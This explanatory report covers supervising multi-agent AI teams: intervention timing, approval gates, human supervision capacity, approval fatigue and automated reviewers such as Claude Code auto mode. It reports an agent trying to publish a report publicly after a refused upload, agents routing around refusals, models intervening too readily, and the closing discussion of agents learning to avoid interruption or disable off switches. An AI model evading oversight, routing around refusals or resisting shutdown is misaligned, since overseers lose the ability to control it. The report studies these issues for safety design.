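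A new instruction can change what agents do next, but it does not make them revisit earlier work. A correction in a tool result reaches only the agent that made the call. Editing the original message and running again makes the team revisit every decision, though it cannot change the supplier's records. Of the Editor's options, repeating an earlier agent's work and everything that depended on it comes closest to redirecting a running team, provided the runtime has recorded those dependencies. Retinraj's experiment showed that a few missing dependency links can hide much of the dependent work.

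Zhang calls steerability an under-addressed problem. *MAS-Gate* addresses only part of it, because it trains the Editor but not the agents. The agents may therefore still ignore a well-chosen correction, as AGDebugger's users found.

The controller also has to find the decision that caused the problem, and current methods often fail at this. Lin and colleagues gave five language models the complete records of failed runs together with the correct answers. On one benchmark, the models named the exact step at fault in 21% to 41% of cases. On another, where researchers had planted an error in one agent, the models named the right agent in 34% to 53% of cases. A ranked list of suspicious steps or agents, based on the contribution scores, improved nine of the ten results, but never by more than six percentage points. A controller in the middle of a run has neither the complete record nor the correct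 answer, so it would probably do worse.

*AgentTether* had more success at finding the right region. In 78 failed banking runs by a single agent, the first wrong or missing action came a median of four required steps, and up to 26 steps, before the end. The region the software flagged included that action in 56 runs (72%). However, its best guess at a single step was off by a median of 5.5 steps, compared with 6 for a simple rule that favoured the most recent steps.

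If a controller can tell roughly where an error occurred but not at which step, it should go back to a point before that whole region and rerun everything after it. The two successful users of AGDebugger also made their changes early. Going further back means repeating more work and reconciling more outside effects. If wrong orders appear and the purchasing manager cannot tell whether the planner's request named the wrong product or the researcher misread it, the manager can rewrite the request to specify the product exactly and have both the researcher and the buyer restart from there.

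## When does intervening help, and when does it do harm?

Stopping or redirecting a team can do more harm than good, but so can leaving it alone for too long. In the purchasing example, the harm from waiting too long is easy to calculate.

### What a delay costs

Suppose the wrong quotes begin at 10:00, as before, but the manager doesn't notice until just before 10:30. By then the buyer has placed 15 wrong orders worth €6,000. The supplier still accepts cancellations for the last five, but the other ten, worth €4,000, can no longer be cancelled.

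Let *T* be the number of minutes between the first wrong order and the moment when the manager has stopped the buyer and sent the cancellations. If *T* is greater than 10, then

loss ≈ €200 × (*T* − 10)

and if *T* is 10 or less, the loss is zero. The true figure can be up to €400 higher, because the buyer spends in whole orders.

*T* includes the time to notice the fault, decide what to do, stop the buyer and reach the supplier. If noticing the fault takes 30 minutes, a switch that stops the buyer in one second instead of thirty saves less than €100. An alert that cuts *T* from 30 minutes to 10 saves the whole €4,000.

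If the supplier refused all cancellations, the ten-minute grace period would disappear and a 30-minute delay would cost the full €6,000.

### When an approval gate is worth the wait

An approval gate can prevent this loss, but it also delays every correct order. Let *q* be the chance that an order is wrong, *s* the share of wrong orders that the reviewer catches, and *L* the loss from a wrong order that goes through. Each review takes *w* minutes, and each minute costs *c*, including the reviewer's time. The gate is worthwhile if the loss it prevents exceeds the cost of waiting:

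*qsL* > *cw*, or *q* > *cw* / (*sL*)

Suppose the manager catches 90% of wrong orders and spends five minutes on each review, at €2 a minute, so a review costs €10. If orders are final and a wrong one loses €400, the gate saves money when *q* is above 10/360, or one wrong order in 36. If the supplier allowed free cancellation at any time, *L* would be close to zero and hardly any error rate would justify the wait. The manager could check orders afterwards instead.

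If orders can be cancelled only within ten minutes, checking them afterwards works only if the manager keeps up with the buyer. The manager would finish the first review at 10:05, the second at 10:10 and the third at 10:15, 11 minutes after the buyer placed that order at 10:04. Every later review would also end too late. A gate avoids this because the buyer waits for each answer.

The threshold of one in 36 applies if each wrong order is a separate accident. But the researcher's fault produces a long run of wrong orders, so catching the first may save €4,000. If *q* is instead the chance that an order begins such a run, the threshold falls to 10/3,600, or one in 360.

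Because faults come in runs, the manager doesn't need to check every order. If the gate holds only every fifth order, at most four wrong ones get through before the manager sees one. In the worst case, the buyer submits the fifth wrong order at 10:08 and the manager refuses it at 10:13, too late to cancel the orders from 10:00 and 10:02. The loss is €800 instead of €4,000, and the average cost of checking falls from €10 to €2 per order. This assumes the manager recognises the wrong product.

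### Recovery and disruption

Besides causing delay, a needless intervention can derail an agent that was about to succeed. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for weighing this risk against the runs that an intervention rescues.

Suppose an agent attempts the same tasks twice, once alone and once with a program that may intervene. Three rates describe the outcome:

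- *p* is the share of tasks that the agent fails when left alone.
- *r*, the recovery rate, is the share of those failures that become successes with intervention.
- *d*, the disruption rate, is the share of the agent's successes that become failures with intervention.

Intervention rescues a share *pr* of all tasks and ruins a share (1 − *p*)*d*, so

change in success rate = *pr* − (1 − *p*)*d*

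This is positive when *pr* > *d* − *pd*. Moving the last term to the left gives *p*(*r* + *d*) > *d*, and therefore

*p* > *d* / (*r* + *d*)

If disruption and recovery are equally likely, intervention helps only an agent that fails more than half its tasks.

Vasudev and colleagues estimated the rates in a pilot with 50 simulated household tasks and a small model, Qwen-3-8B, and found *p* ≈ 0.89, *r* ≈ 0.12 and *d* ≈ 0.56. The agent's failure rate, *p*, was above the threshold of 0.56/0.68, or about 0.82, so it failed often enough for intervention to help. Out of 100 tasks, intervention would rescue about 10.7 of the 89 failures and ruin about 6.2 of the 11 successes, a net gain of about 4.5 percentage points.

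### Testing an accurate critic

The main experiment tested agents working alone. A second language model, the critic, monitored each agent and estimated the probability that it would fail. If the estimate exceeded 60%, the software intervened, up to three times per task. One method undid the agent's last action and had it try again. The other kept the action and added a warning. The researchers tested both methods with the critic's raw estimates and with estimates adjusted for overconfidence.

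The critic separated failures from successes well on tasks it had not seen in training, with an AUROC of 0.94. AUROC is the chance that the critic assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen failure than to a randomly chosen success. Guessing would score 0.5, and perfect ranking would score 1.

The table compares three models on three benchmarks. HotPotQA questions require facts from several documents, GAIA has varied assistant tasks, and ALFWorld has the household tasks.

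| Benchmark | Model | Success alone | Success with the critic, worst to best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA, 100 tasks | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7–54.7% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7–70.3% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7–38.5% |
| GAIA, 30 tasks | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 8.9–14.5% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3–31.1% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 12.2–16.7% |
| ALFWorld, 202 tasks | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9–8.6% |
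| | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 13.4–15.8% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 15.3–16.6% |

No version outperformed the unassisted agent on HotPotQA or GAIA. MiniMax-M2.1 lost 30 points on GAIA even with the least harmful version. The largest statistically significant gain was 2.8 points, for Qwen-3-8B on ALFWorld. The researchers consider its size uncertain because it is close to the smallest effect they could detect.

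On the question-answering tasks, the disruptions happened at the start. In every case Vasudev and colleagues identified, the agent alone would have finished correctly within its first two steps. One question asked which star of *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*. The agent had the answer immediately, but the critic's first intervention made it search, the search triggered another intervention, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. Such cascades affected MiniMax-M2.1 most. The share of HotPotQA questions it left unanswered rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

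Better timing made interventions slightly less harmful on HotPotQA. Qwen-3-8B answered 57% of the questions correctly on its own, 49% when the software intervened at random moments as often as the critic would have, 51% with the critic, and 53% when interventions were allowed only after the fifth step. The paper recommends avoiding early interventions, but in its ALFWorld tests, waiting until later in the run removed the gain for Qwen-3-8B, so early help seems to have mattered where the agent usually failed.

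A more accurate critic would have limited value. A perfect one would leave every successful run alone, so *d* would be zero and the gain would be *pr*. The researchers put this ceiling at 4 to 7.7 points on HotPotQA. Qwen-3-8B failed 43% of the questions, so with a gain of 7.7 points, even perfectly targeted interventions would rescue only about 18% of its failures. The rest of the problem is how the agent responds to a correction. A more detailed warning, written for the specific situation, raised Qwen-3-8B's success rate from 49.7% to 54% but lowered MiniMax-M2.1's from 36.7% to 24.7%.

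Running each task twice and always choosing the better result would have gained 6.7 to 11 points. That figure also assumes perfect judgement. When the critic made the choice in a small trial, one model gained 1.5 points and another lost 2.6. The purchasing team could have the researcher collect quotes twice and choose the better set, but it could not have the buyer place real orders twice.

### How far the rule can be trusted

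The rule is arithmetic, so it holds for the runs that supplied its three rates. There is little evidence on whether those rates carry over to new tasks. The pilot's percentages are consistent with 150 runs and 16 successes, nine of which were ruined by intervention. If so, the true disruption rate could plausibly be anywhere from a third to three-quarters, which puts the threshold between 74% and 86%.

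The agent also failed on 94% of the full set of household tasks, a higher rate than in the pilot. With that failure rate and the pilot's values of *r* and *d*, the rule predicts a gain of about 8 points. The versions that undid the last action did help, as expected from the pilot, but they gained only 1.1 and 2.1 points.

Some of the paper's counts are also hard to reconcile with its success rates. For GLM-4.7 on the two question sets, it lists 58 recoveries and 13 disruptions, which would be a clear improvement, yet the model's success rate fell or stayed level in every version. The large losses for MiniMax-M2.1 don't depend on these counts, because they come from comparing success rates directly.

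A designer should therefore use the rule mainly as a reason to run a trial. Vasudev and colleagues suggest running 50 to 100 tasks from the same domain as the real work, each with and without intervention. The purchasing manager would need a simulated supplier for the trial. A team of agents would also need its own measurements, because intervening on the researcher could rescue its task but disrupt the buyer's.

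Researchers seldom measure whether intervening helps or does harm. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026) reviewed 50 works on collaboration between people and AI and found that benchmarks for sensing a situation reward accurate estimates but seldom test whether acting on those estimates helps.

### When a stop is right even though the task fails

The rule counts completed tasks and gives each the same weight, so it can never justify a permanent stop. A stopped run never finishes its task, so *r* is 0, *d* is 1, and the threshold is 1, which no failure rate can exceed. But a manager stops a faulty buyer for reasons other than completing the shopping, and the rule doesn't account for them.

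For a safety stop, the comparison should be between the harm prevented and the cost of a false alarm. Let *f* be the probability, given everything the manager knows at that moment, that the team is doing harm. Let *H* be the harm that a stop would prevent and *G* the cost of stopping a healthy team. Stopping is worthwhile when

*fH* > (1 − *f*)*G*, or *f* > *G* / (*G* + *H*)

Suppose a stop would prevent the €4,000 loss, and halting a healthy team for an hour costs €500 in late orders. The manager should stop the team if the chance of a fault is above 500/4,500, or about 11%.

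Stopping the team can therefore be right even when most alarms are false. Suppose the team has a fault on 100 of 10,000 mornings, and a detector catches 90% of the faults but also raises an alarm on 5% of healthy mornings. It raises 90 true alarms and 495 false ones. Only about 15% of the alarms are real, but that is above the 11% threshold, so the manager should act on each one, at least until a quick check shows whether there is a fault.

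The same detector would give little reason to interfere with an agent answering trivia questions, where a wrong answer is no worse than a missed one. Vasudev and colleagues' results are evidence about that kind of help, but they don't measure how much harm an intervention prevents.

Some harm can also come from the stop itself, as when a halted agent leaves a payment half finished. That belongs in *G*.

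### Do people agree on when to intervene?

A detector needs examples of the right moment to intervene, which usually come from people. Modgil (2026), in *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, checked whether people agree on these moments. Three trained annotators, working separately with the same written instructions, read the record of one run in which a coding agent took 56 actions to repair a fault in an astronomy program. They marked each action at which somebody should have made the agent pause, reflect on its approach or clarify what it was unsure about. The instructions said that such moments should be the exception.

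The annotators marked 8, 6 and 15 actions. Two of them agreed on six actions, but all three never marked the same one. Modgil measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the observed disagreement *D*<sub>o</sub> with the disagreement *D*<sub>e</sub> that chance would produce:

α = 1 − *D*<sub>o</sub> / *D*<sub>e</sub> = 1 − 0.2738 / 0.2874 ≈ 0.05

A score of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers commonly want at least 0.667 before they rely on such labels even tentatively. The annotators agreed no better on what kind of intervention to make. One wanted the agent to clarify something where another wanted it to reflect.

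The exact figure means little because it comes from a single run and three annotators, one of whom had to start again after marking 53 of the 56 actions. Still, the agent eventually fixed the fault without help. By Vasudev and colleagues' accounting, none of the marked interventions could have rescued the run, although some might have saved time.

Modgil also compared four kinds of automatic trigger with the annotators' marks, and none timed its interventions well. One kind used a running score of how frustrated or confused the agent appeared, based on its actions and their results. Across five runs, these triggers fired on 39% to 83% of all actions, because the score rose past its threshold and stayed there.

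Modgil first said the agents were failing to recover from difficulty, but later withdrew that explanation. The software had no way to lower the score when things improved, and a programming error kept the score from fading with time. So the high firing rates are evidence about the monitor, not the agents. Similarly, if the purchasing manager had an alarm that counted price warnings and never reset, it would sound on every order after enough small warnings.

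Another kind looked for combinations of this score with recent errors, and another looked for telling phrases in the agent's reasoning. The last kind used a language model to judge each action. The smallest model never flagged an action for intervention. Two larger ones flagged up to 32% of the actions for a given type of intervention, but rarely the ones the main annotator had marked. Their best F1 score, which combines the share of flags that were correct with the share of marked actions that were found, was 0.22 out of 1. The same model with identical settings flagged actions for reflection six times in one test and 13 times in another.

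Since the annotators disagreed with one another, no trigger could have matched all of them. The triggers did roughly match the annotators on the troubled stretch of the run, between about the 29th and 50th actions. *AgentTether*'s search for errors was also better at finding the right region than the right step.

A hook at a fixed point, such as the ordering tool, avoids much of this difficulty. The manager still has to judge whether an order is wrong, but doesn't have to decide when to interrupt.

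### Letting a team settle first

Research on robot swarms gives another reason to wait. A swarm is a large group of simple robots that coordinate by responding to their neighbours. An operator can direct the whole group with a single command, but the robots need time before they are all following it.

Researchers found that neglecting a robot swarm sometimes helps its performance, and called this neglect benevolence. Studies of robots that work independently assume that neglect does no good, and use neglect tolerance, which is how long an operator can ignore a robot before its performance drops. *Robust Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms* (Sycara, 2016) defines neglect benevolence for a given system, goal, command and measure of performance. A swarm's state is neglect benevolent if giving the command in that state leads to worse performance than giving it later.

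If the measure is the time taken to reach the goal, the definition can take the form of an inequality. Let *x*(*t*) be the swarm's state after the operator has waited *t* seconds, and let *S*(*x*) be the time the swarm needs to reach the goal if the command comes in state *x*. The starting state is neglect benevolent if, for some wait *t* greater than zero,

*t* + *S*(*x*(*t*)) < *S*(*x*(0))

For example, suppose a command given now would take 60 seconds to get the swarm to its goal, but one given 20 seconds from now would take only 30. Waiting would get the swarm there in a total of 50 seconds, ten seconds sooner.

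In one of Sycara's demonstrations, an immediate command split the swarm and only four robots reached the goal. When the operator delayed the same command, all of them reached it. In another demonstration, where robots had to change formation, a command after 10 seconds came too early, and the best time was after 20.6 seconds. *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues, 2014) proves that this benefit of waiting exists in a class of linear systems, a standard mathematical model of motion, and gives a method for calculating the best time for a command.

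The effect first appeared in an experiment reported in *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012). In it, 21 people steered 40 simulated robots across a field to find 40 hidden targets. A target counted as found only when at least six robots detected it at the same time, so the operators had reason to keep the swarm close together.

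Each robot misjudged the commanded direction by a random amount, then corrected itself every two seconds by averaging its direction with its neighbours'. Given enough time, connected robots ended up moving in the same direction. Each new direction from the operator introduced new errors, so the robots had to start averaging again.

Each operator tried three conditions. In the first, commands and reports arrived without delay. In the second, each took ten seconds to arrive, so the operator saw the result of a command only after twenty seconds. The third had the same delays, but the screen also showed predictions of where the robots would be.

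| | No delay | Delay | Delay with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction commands per person | 27.8 | 17.8 | 18.9 |
| Connectivity of the swarm | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |
| Targets found | 19.9 | 16.7 | 18.9 |

The connectivity figure measures how firmly the robots' network of neighbours holds together, and is zero if the swarm has broken into separate groups. Operators who had to wait gave fewer commands, and their swarms stayed better connected. Walker and colleagues take this as support for neglect benevolence.

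But the delayed operators also found fewer targets, so delay did not improve the mission overall. Delay both slowed the operators down and left them with old information. The third condition, which added predictions to the screen, partly separates these effects. Operators in that condition still gave about a third fewer commands than operators without delay, but they did not find significantly fewer targets, so frequent commands had apparently helped little. A fairer test would give operators current information and limit how often they could send a command.

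Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015), in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*, found that operators can learn roughly how long it is best to wait before intervening, and that a display showing how close the robots are to agreement can help. Calculating the best moment exactly is complicated, so the survey *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018) suggests estimating it partly from the time since the last intervention.

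These results suggest a plausible way for redirection to go wrong, though they don't show that language-model agents would behave like a swarm, since such agents don't average their directions with their neighbours. Suppose the manager tells the purchasing team to switch to supplier B, and the researcher needs six minutes to collect B's quotes. After five minutes the manager sees no progress and sends a reworded instruction, so the researcher starts its search again. A manager who did this every five minutes would never get the quotes. The cascades in Vasudev and colleagues' experiment were similar, in that one intervention led the agent into behaviour that provoked the next.

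A simple safeguard is to hold a second instruction until every affected agent has confirmed the first and finished the step it was on, with a time limit in case one never does. A display showing which agents have switched to B would give the manager a reason to wait.

Only redirections need this kind of wait. Blocking the ordering tool does not require the team to settle, so the manager should do that first, as in a restart, and then give the researcher its six minutes.

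## Should a person or an automated controller operate the hooks?

A manager can watch one purchasing team and judge when to step in, but with ten teams, the manager may not notice that one needs help. The choice between a person and a program therefore depends first on how many agents one person can supervise.

### How many agents can one person supervise?

Robotics researchers estimate this number with a measure called fan-out. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, build it from two times. Neglect time, NT, is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance drops below a chosen threshold. Interaction time, IT, is how long a person then needs to bring it back to its best. While one robot works unattended, the person can deal with NT/IT others, so

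fan-out = NT/IT + 1

If an agent runs well for 20 minutes after each 2-minute intervention, one person can help ten other agents before the first needs attention again. The fan-out, the number of agents one person can manage, is therefore 20/2 + 1 = 11.

Eleven agents is an upper limit, because eleven interventions of 2 minutes fill the whole 22-minute cycle and leave the person no break. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Staying under 70% limits the person to seven agents.

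The formula also assumes that agents never need help simultaneously and that the person always notices when one does. Cummings and Mitchell therefore add a wait time, WT:

fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

If the person takes three minutes to notice an agent's problem and then spends one minute helping another agent first, the fan-out falls to 20/6 + 1, or about 4.3. IT also includes the time needed to regain context. If the person spends two more minutes reading what the agent has been doing, the fan-out is 20/8 + 1 = 3.5, so one person can supervise only three agents.

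In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, 12 people each supervised four simulated drones during 30-minute missions. Including wait times lowered the estimated number of drones one person could supervise by 36% to 67%, depending on the software they used. Problems the operator hadn't noticed caused 63% of the waiting in quiet missions and 72% in busy ones. Operators struggled most with software that recommended schedule changes, because they became absorbed in improving the schedule and lost track of the drones. Only three people used each version of the software, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

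People may also misjudge how long an agent can run alone. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) found in *Fan-Out Revisited* that the two most common models of fan-out, the number of agents one person can manage, overestimate it because they ignore this misjudgment. If each check takes two minutes and a manager checks every six minutes on agents that could run alone for 20, the fan-out is 6/2 + 1 = 4 instead of 20/2 + 1 = 11.

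The basic formula is harder to apply to teams of agents because it covers only robots whose performance doesn't depend on one another. When the researcher in the purchasing team sends wrong quotes, the buyer and the bookkeeper soon need attention too. For a mixed group of robots, Crandall and colleagues check whether each robot's neglect time is long enough for the person to deal with the others. The manager can leave the buyer alone for at most ten minutes and still be able to cancel every wrong order. If the other four agents need three minutes each, dealing with them takes 12 minutes, so one person cannot supervise the whole team.

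### How people supervise coding agents

The best field data comes from coding agents, where one person usually works with one agent and perhaps its subagents. Much of this data comes from Anthropic, which sells a coding agent.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code use in late 2025 and early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved every action in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

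Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop approving each action and instead watch the agent, stepping in when necessary. This is plausible, but users also have more opportunity to interrupt an agent that no longer stops for approval, and the interrupt rate does not show whether they step in at the right moments. About 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

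Sometimes the agent pauses itself. On complex tasks, Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic cautions that these pauses may not come at the right moments.

Users seem to examine plans more closely than individual actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), they approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of plans. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, the call that ends the planning stage made up only 0.1% of nearly two million tool calls, but it was the last call before 14.7% of hard interruptions.

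A purchasing manager might therefore do more good by reading the morning's plan than by confirming every order, but the orders would still need some check for later mistakes.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue means that people examine requests less carefully after seeing many of them. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) illustrates this with two imaginary guards for the same coding agent. One sends its reviewer five approval requests, and the reviewer reads each carefully. The other sends hundreds, which appears to provide more oversight, but by the three-hundredth the reviewer is clicking "approve" out of habit and lets a malicious action through.

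A high approval rate does not prove that reviewers are fatigued or that they trust the agents. If 97 of 100 commands are harmless, a perfectly careful reviewer also approves 97%. Reviewers may also approve requests for reasons other than trust. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping the review when short of time.

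To test how well people review permission requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what looked like an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no effect. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automated reviewer, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). In 800 cases only auto mode blocked the command, and in six only the tester did.

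Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue could explain the decline, but people who got through 50 requests may have been less careful from the start. Testers also had nothing of their own at risk in the test environment, so developers might be more careful with their own projects. The low initial rate suggests that many testers were not reading closely even before they had time to tire.

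Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manual-approval sessions and 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions. Users mostly chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

The software developer Simon Willison accepts that automated review is better than constant requests for approval. But Willison (2026) points out that auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

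*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that weak human review was a factor in 105. In 80, the user had allowed actions without review. In 31, the approval request gave the user too little information to judge the action, for example because it named a script without showing what the script would do. Some reports involved both problems.

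*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) adds that judging an action may require information the action doesn't contain. A request to buy twelve units for €400 looks reasonable even if the researcher found the wrong product. The manager can spot the mistake only if the request also shows the matching line of the shopping list.

Designers can also reduce how often agents ask for approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* cites Anthropic's report that Claude Code made 84% fewer requests when its actions could run freely inside a sandbox, an isolated area where they can do little damage. Designers could similarly let the purchasing team spend a small budget before it needs approval.

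### Do language models intervene too readily?

A program doesn't get tired, but it may intervene too often. *AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with people in a setting like tutoring. A small model played a student and wrote out its reasoning on 30 brain teasers. The teacher, either a person or one of four larger models, read it 50 characters at a time and could interrupt once with a message. Twenty-five people took part, each with six puzzles.

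The models intervened in 94% of cases and the people in 74%. On average, the models intervened 24% of the way through the student's reasoning and the people 74% of the way through.

The student would have solved six of the puzzles without help. The models intervened on those 72% of the time, and the people 37%. If all puzzles appeared equally often, it follows that the models also intervened on nearly every puzzle the student would have failed, while the people missed about one in six.

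When models could read the student's entire reasoning and knew whether the answer was right, they became more selective and stopped intervening on the six puzzles altogether. Another 25 people given the same information still intervened on 40% of them, sometimes only to praise the student or point out a flawed step. The early interventions therefore came partly from not having this information, which a controller in the middle of a run also lacks. Telling the models to intervene only if truly necessary made little difference.

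The results may not carry over to supervising agents, because a tutor has a reason to let a student struggle, while nobody benefits from letting the buyer work out its own mistake. The models, such as GPT-5.2, are also no longer the newest. Still, a designer who uses a language model to operate a hook should measure how often it interrupts healthy runs, since this can ruin work that would have succeeded.

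### Rules, classifiers and reasoning models

Automated controllers come in three main types. A fixed rule checks a condition that someone wrote down. A learned classifier estimates from examples whether an action is dangerous. A language-model supervisor reads the record and reasons about it before deciding.

| Controller | Speed | Typical error | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Fastest | Misses dangers that nobody described | The exact rule that applied |
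| Learned classifier | Fast | Misjudges cases unlike its examples | Usually only a score |
| Language-model supervisor | Slowest | Misreads the situation, and may decide differently next time | A written reason, which may not be the real cause of the decision |

Rules are predictable, but they go out of date. A review of 21 proposals and five commercial agents, cited in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), found that permissions set in advance may not fit later situations. For example, a price limit that made sense in January might block every order after prices rise.

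A classifier's decisions depend on the examples used to train it. If a company trained one on the purchasing manager's past approvals, and the manager had been approving requests out of habit, the classifier would learn to approve requests as readily as the manager did.

Moghaddam and Alipour reviewed 50 works, of which nine used learned policies for intervening and six used rules or thresholds. They report that a simple confidence threshold is enough only under restrictive conditions.

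Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that combines fixed rules with two checks by a language model. The rules first allow safe actions, such as reading a file or editing one inside the project. For every other action, the model gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it says to block, the model checks the action again, this time with reasoning.

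Across 10,000 real actions, the second check reduced the false alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4%. At the buyer's rate of 30 orders an hour, wrongly blocked orders would fall from two or three an hour to one every eight hours. But the share of dangerous actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%. Anthropic measured this on only 52 real cases, so the true figure could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. It did not publish how long either check took.

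In most of the missed cases that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up" work does not authorise overwriting its history. The model reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot lead it to approve an action.

Delegation makes it harder to check whether the user authorised a task, because the orchestrator's instructions look to a subagent like messages from the user. If the planner mistakenly told the buyer to order 1,200 units instead of 12, a supervisor that saw only the buyer's record would find that the order matched the instruction. Auto mode therefore checks a task when an agent delegates it and reviews the subagent's actions when the results come back. The first check can block the task, but the second only adds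 a warning.

### Letting software stop and a person restart

A stop is urgent, but a restart can usually wait until someone understands what happened. This favours having an automated controller stop the agents and a person restart them.

Suppose a program blocks the purchasing team within a second, and the manager takes 20 minutes to decide whether to restart it. The halt costs about €170 if the team was working correctly, at the earlier rate of €500 an hour, but prevents €4,000 of wrong orders if the team was faulty.

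The arrangement also lets one person supervise more agents. Delays in noticing problems caused most of the waiting in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, and an alarm shortens those delays. A stopped agent can also wait for the person's attention without placing further orders.

Auto mode partly works this way. It normally refuses a single action and lets the agent look for a safer way to continue. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, it stops the agent and asks the user. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

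Adding a person does not always improve a program's decisions. Moghaddam and Alipour cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which combinations of people and AI performed worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks.

Approval fatigue can also shift from orders to restarts. The detector in the earlier example raised 585 alarms, of which 495 were false. A manager who always clicked "resume" would be right 85% of the time but would restart every faulty team the detector had caught. The restart screen should therefore show what triggered the stop and require a specific check, such as comparing the latest quote with the shopping list. The program could also be allowed to tighten restrictions by itself but never to loosen them.

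### When no one answers

A hook that asks a person also needs a default for when that person is asleep, busy or away.

| Default | Where it suits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | Work that can be late | The team stalls and its information goes out of date |
| Refuse | Costly or irreversible actions | The agent tries another route to the same result |
| Continue | Cheap, urgent or easily reversed actions | A harmful action goes ahead because nobody saw the request |
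| Escalate | Urgent decisions with high stakes | The next person lacks context or is also away |

LangGraph's interrupt waits indefinitely, which is safe for a single order but could leave the planner and the bookkeeper idle all weekend. Refusing an action instead keeps the team moving, but *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for alternatives after a refusal. In a similar case inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt.

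In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, the most automated drones armed and fired unless the operator objected within 30 seconds, so an operator who had lost track of a drone had in effect consented. Proceeding by default is much easier to justify for a small purchase, such as a €20 order of cleaning supplies.

After too many refusals, auto mode prompts the user, or ends the program if the agent is running where nobody can respond.

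When nobody answers a hook's request for approval of a single order, the choice between refusing and continuing follows the same rule as a safety stop. Suppose an order is final, a wrong one loses €400, and refusing a correct one costs €30 in extra work. Refusing is cheaper on average when the chance that the order is wrong exceeds 30/430, or about 7%. Orders with unusually high prices probably exceed that threshold, so a hook that fires only on those should refuse them. A hook that fires on every routine order might reasonably let them through.

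The runtime can also apply the defaults in sequence. It could hold a suspicious order for five minutes, then ask a deputy, and refuse the order if the deputy hasn't answered after five more. If the supplier allows free cancellation for ten minutes, the buyer could instead place the order immediately, and the runtime could cancel it after nine minutes unless someone has confirmed it. The manager would then have nine minutes to decide without delaying the buyer, but the cancellation would have to reach the supplier within the remaining minute to be free.

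## Can learning agents come to avoid interruption?

A hook can lose its effect if agents learn from being interrupted. Suppose a company retrains its buyer agent every month and rewards it for each morning that ends with full shelves. The purchasing manager often holds large orders for checking, and on those mornings the shelves stay half empty. The training therefore favours any habit that avoids a hold, such as splitting a large order into small ones, even though nobody wants the buyer to evade the manager.

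### How interruptions affect what an agent learns

A reinforcement learning agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. On half of its trips outside it rains, and an operator shuts the robot down and brings it inside, so it earns nothing. A trip outside is then worth 0.5 on average, less than it earns for sorting, so the robot learns to stay indoors and neglect the more important job.

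A robot that could reach its own off switch might learn to disable it, or to get itself switched off if continuing would bring a negative reward. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) therefore asks for agents that "neither seek nor avoid interruptions". *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) asks only that agents not try to prevent requests to shut down, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage such a request.

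Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if it learns to act as well as possible on the assumption that nobody will ever interrupt it again. In their model, an interruption temporarily replaces the agent's policy, which is its rule for choosing actions. Let *I* be 1 when the trigger calls for an interruption and 0 otherwise, and let θ be the probability that the software obeys the trigger. The agent follows

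the interruption policy with probability θ*I*, and its own policy otherwise.

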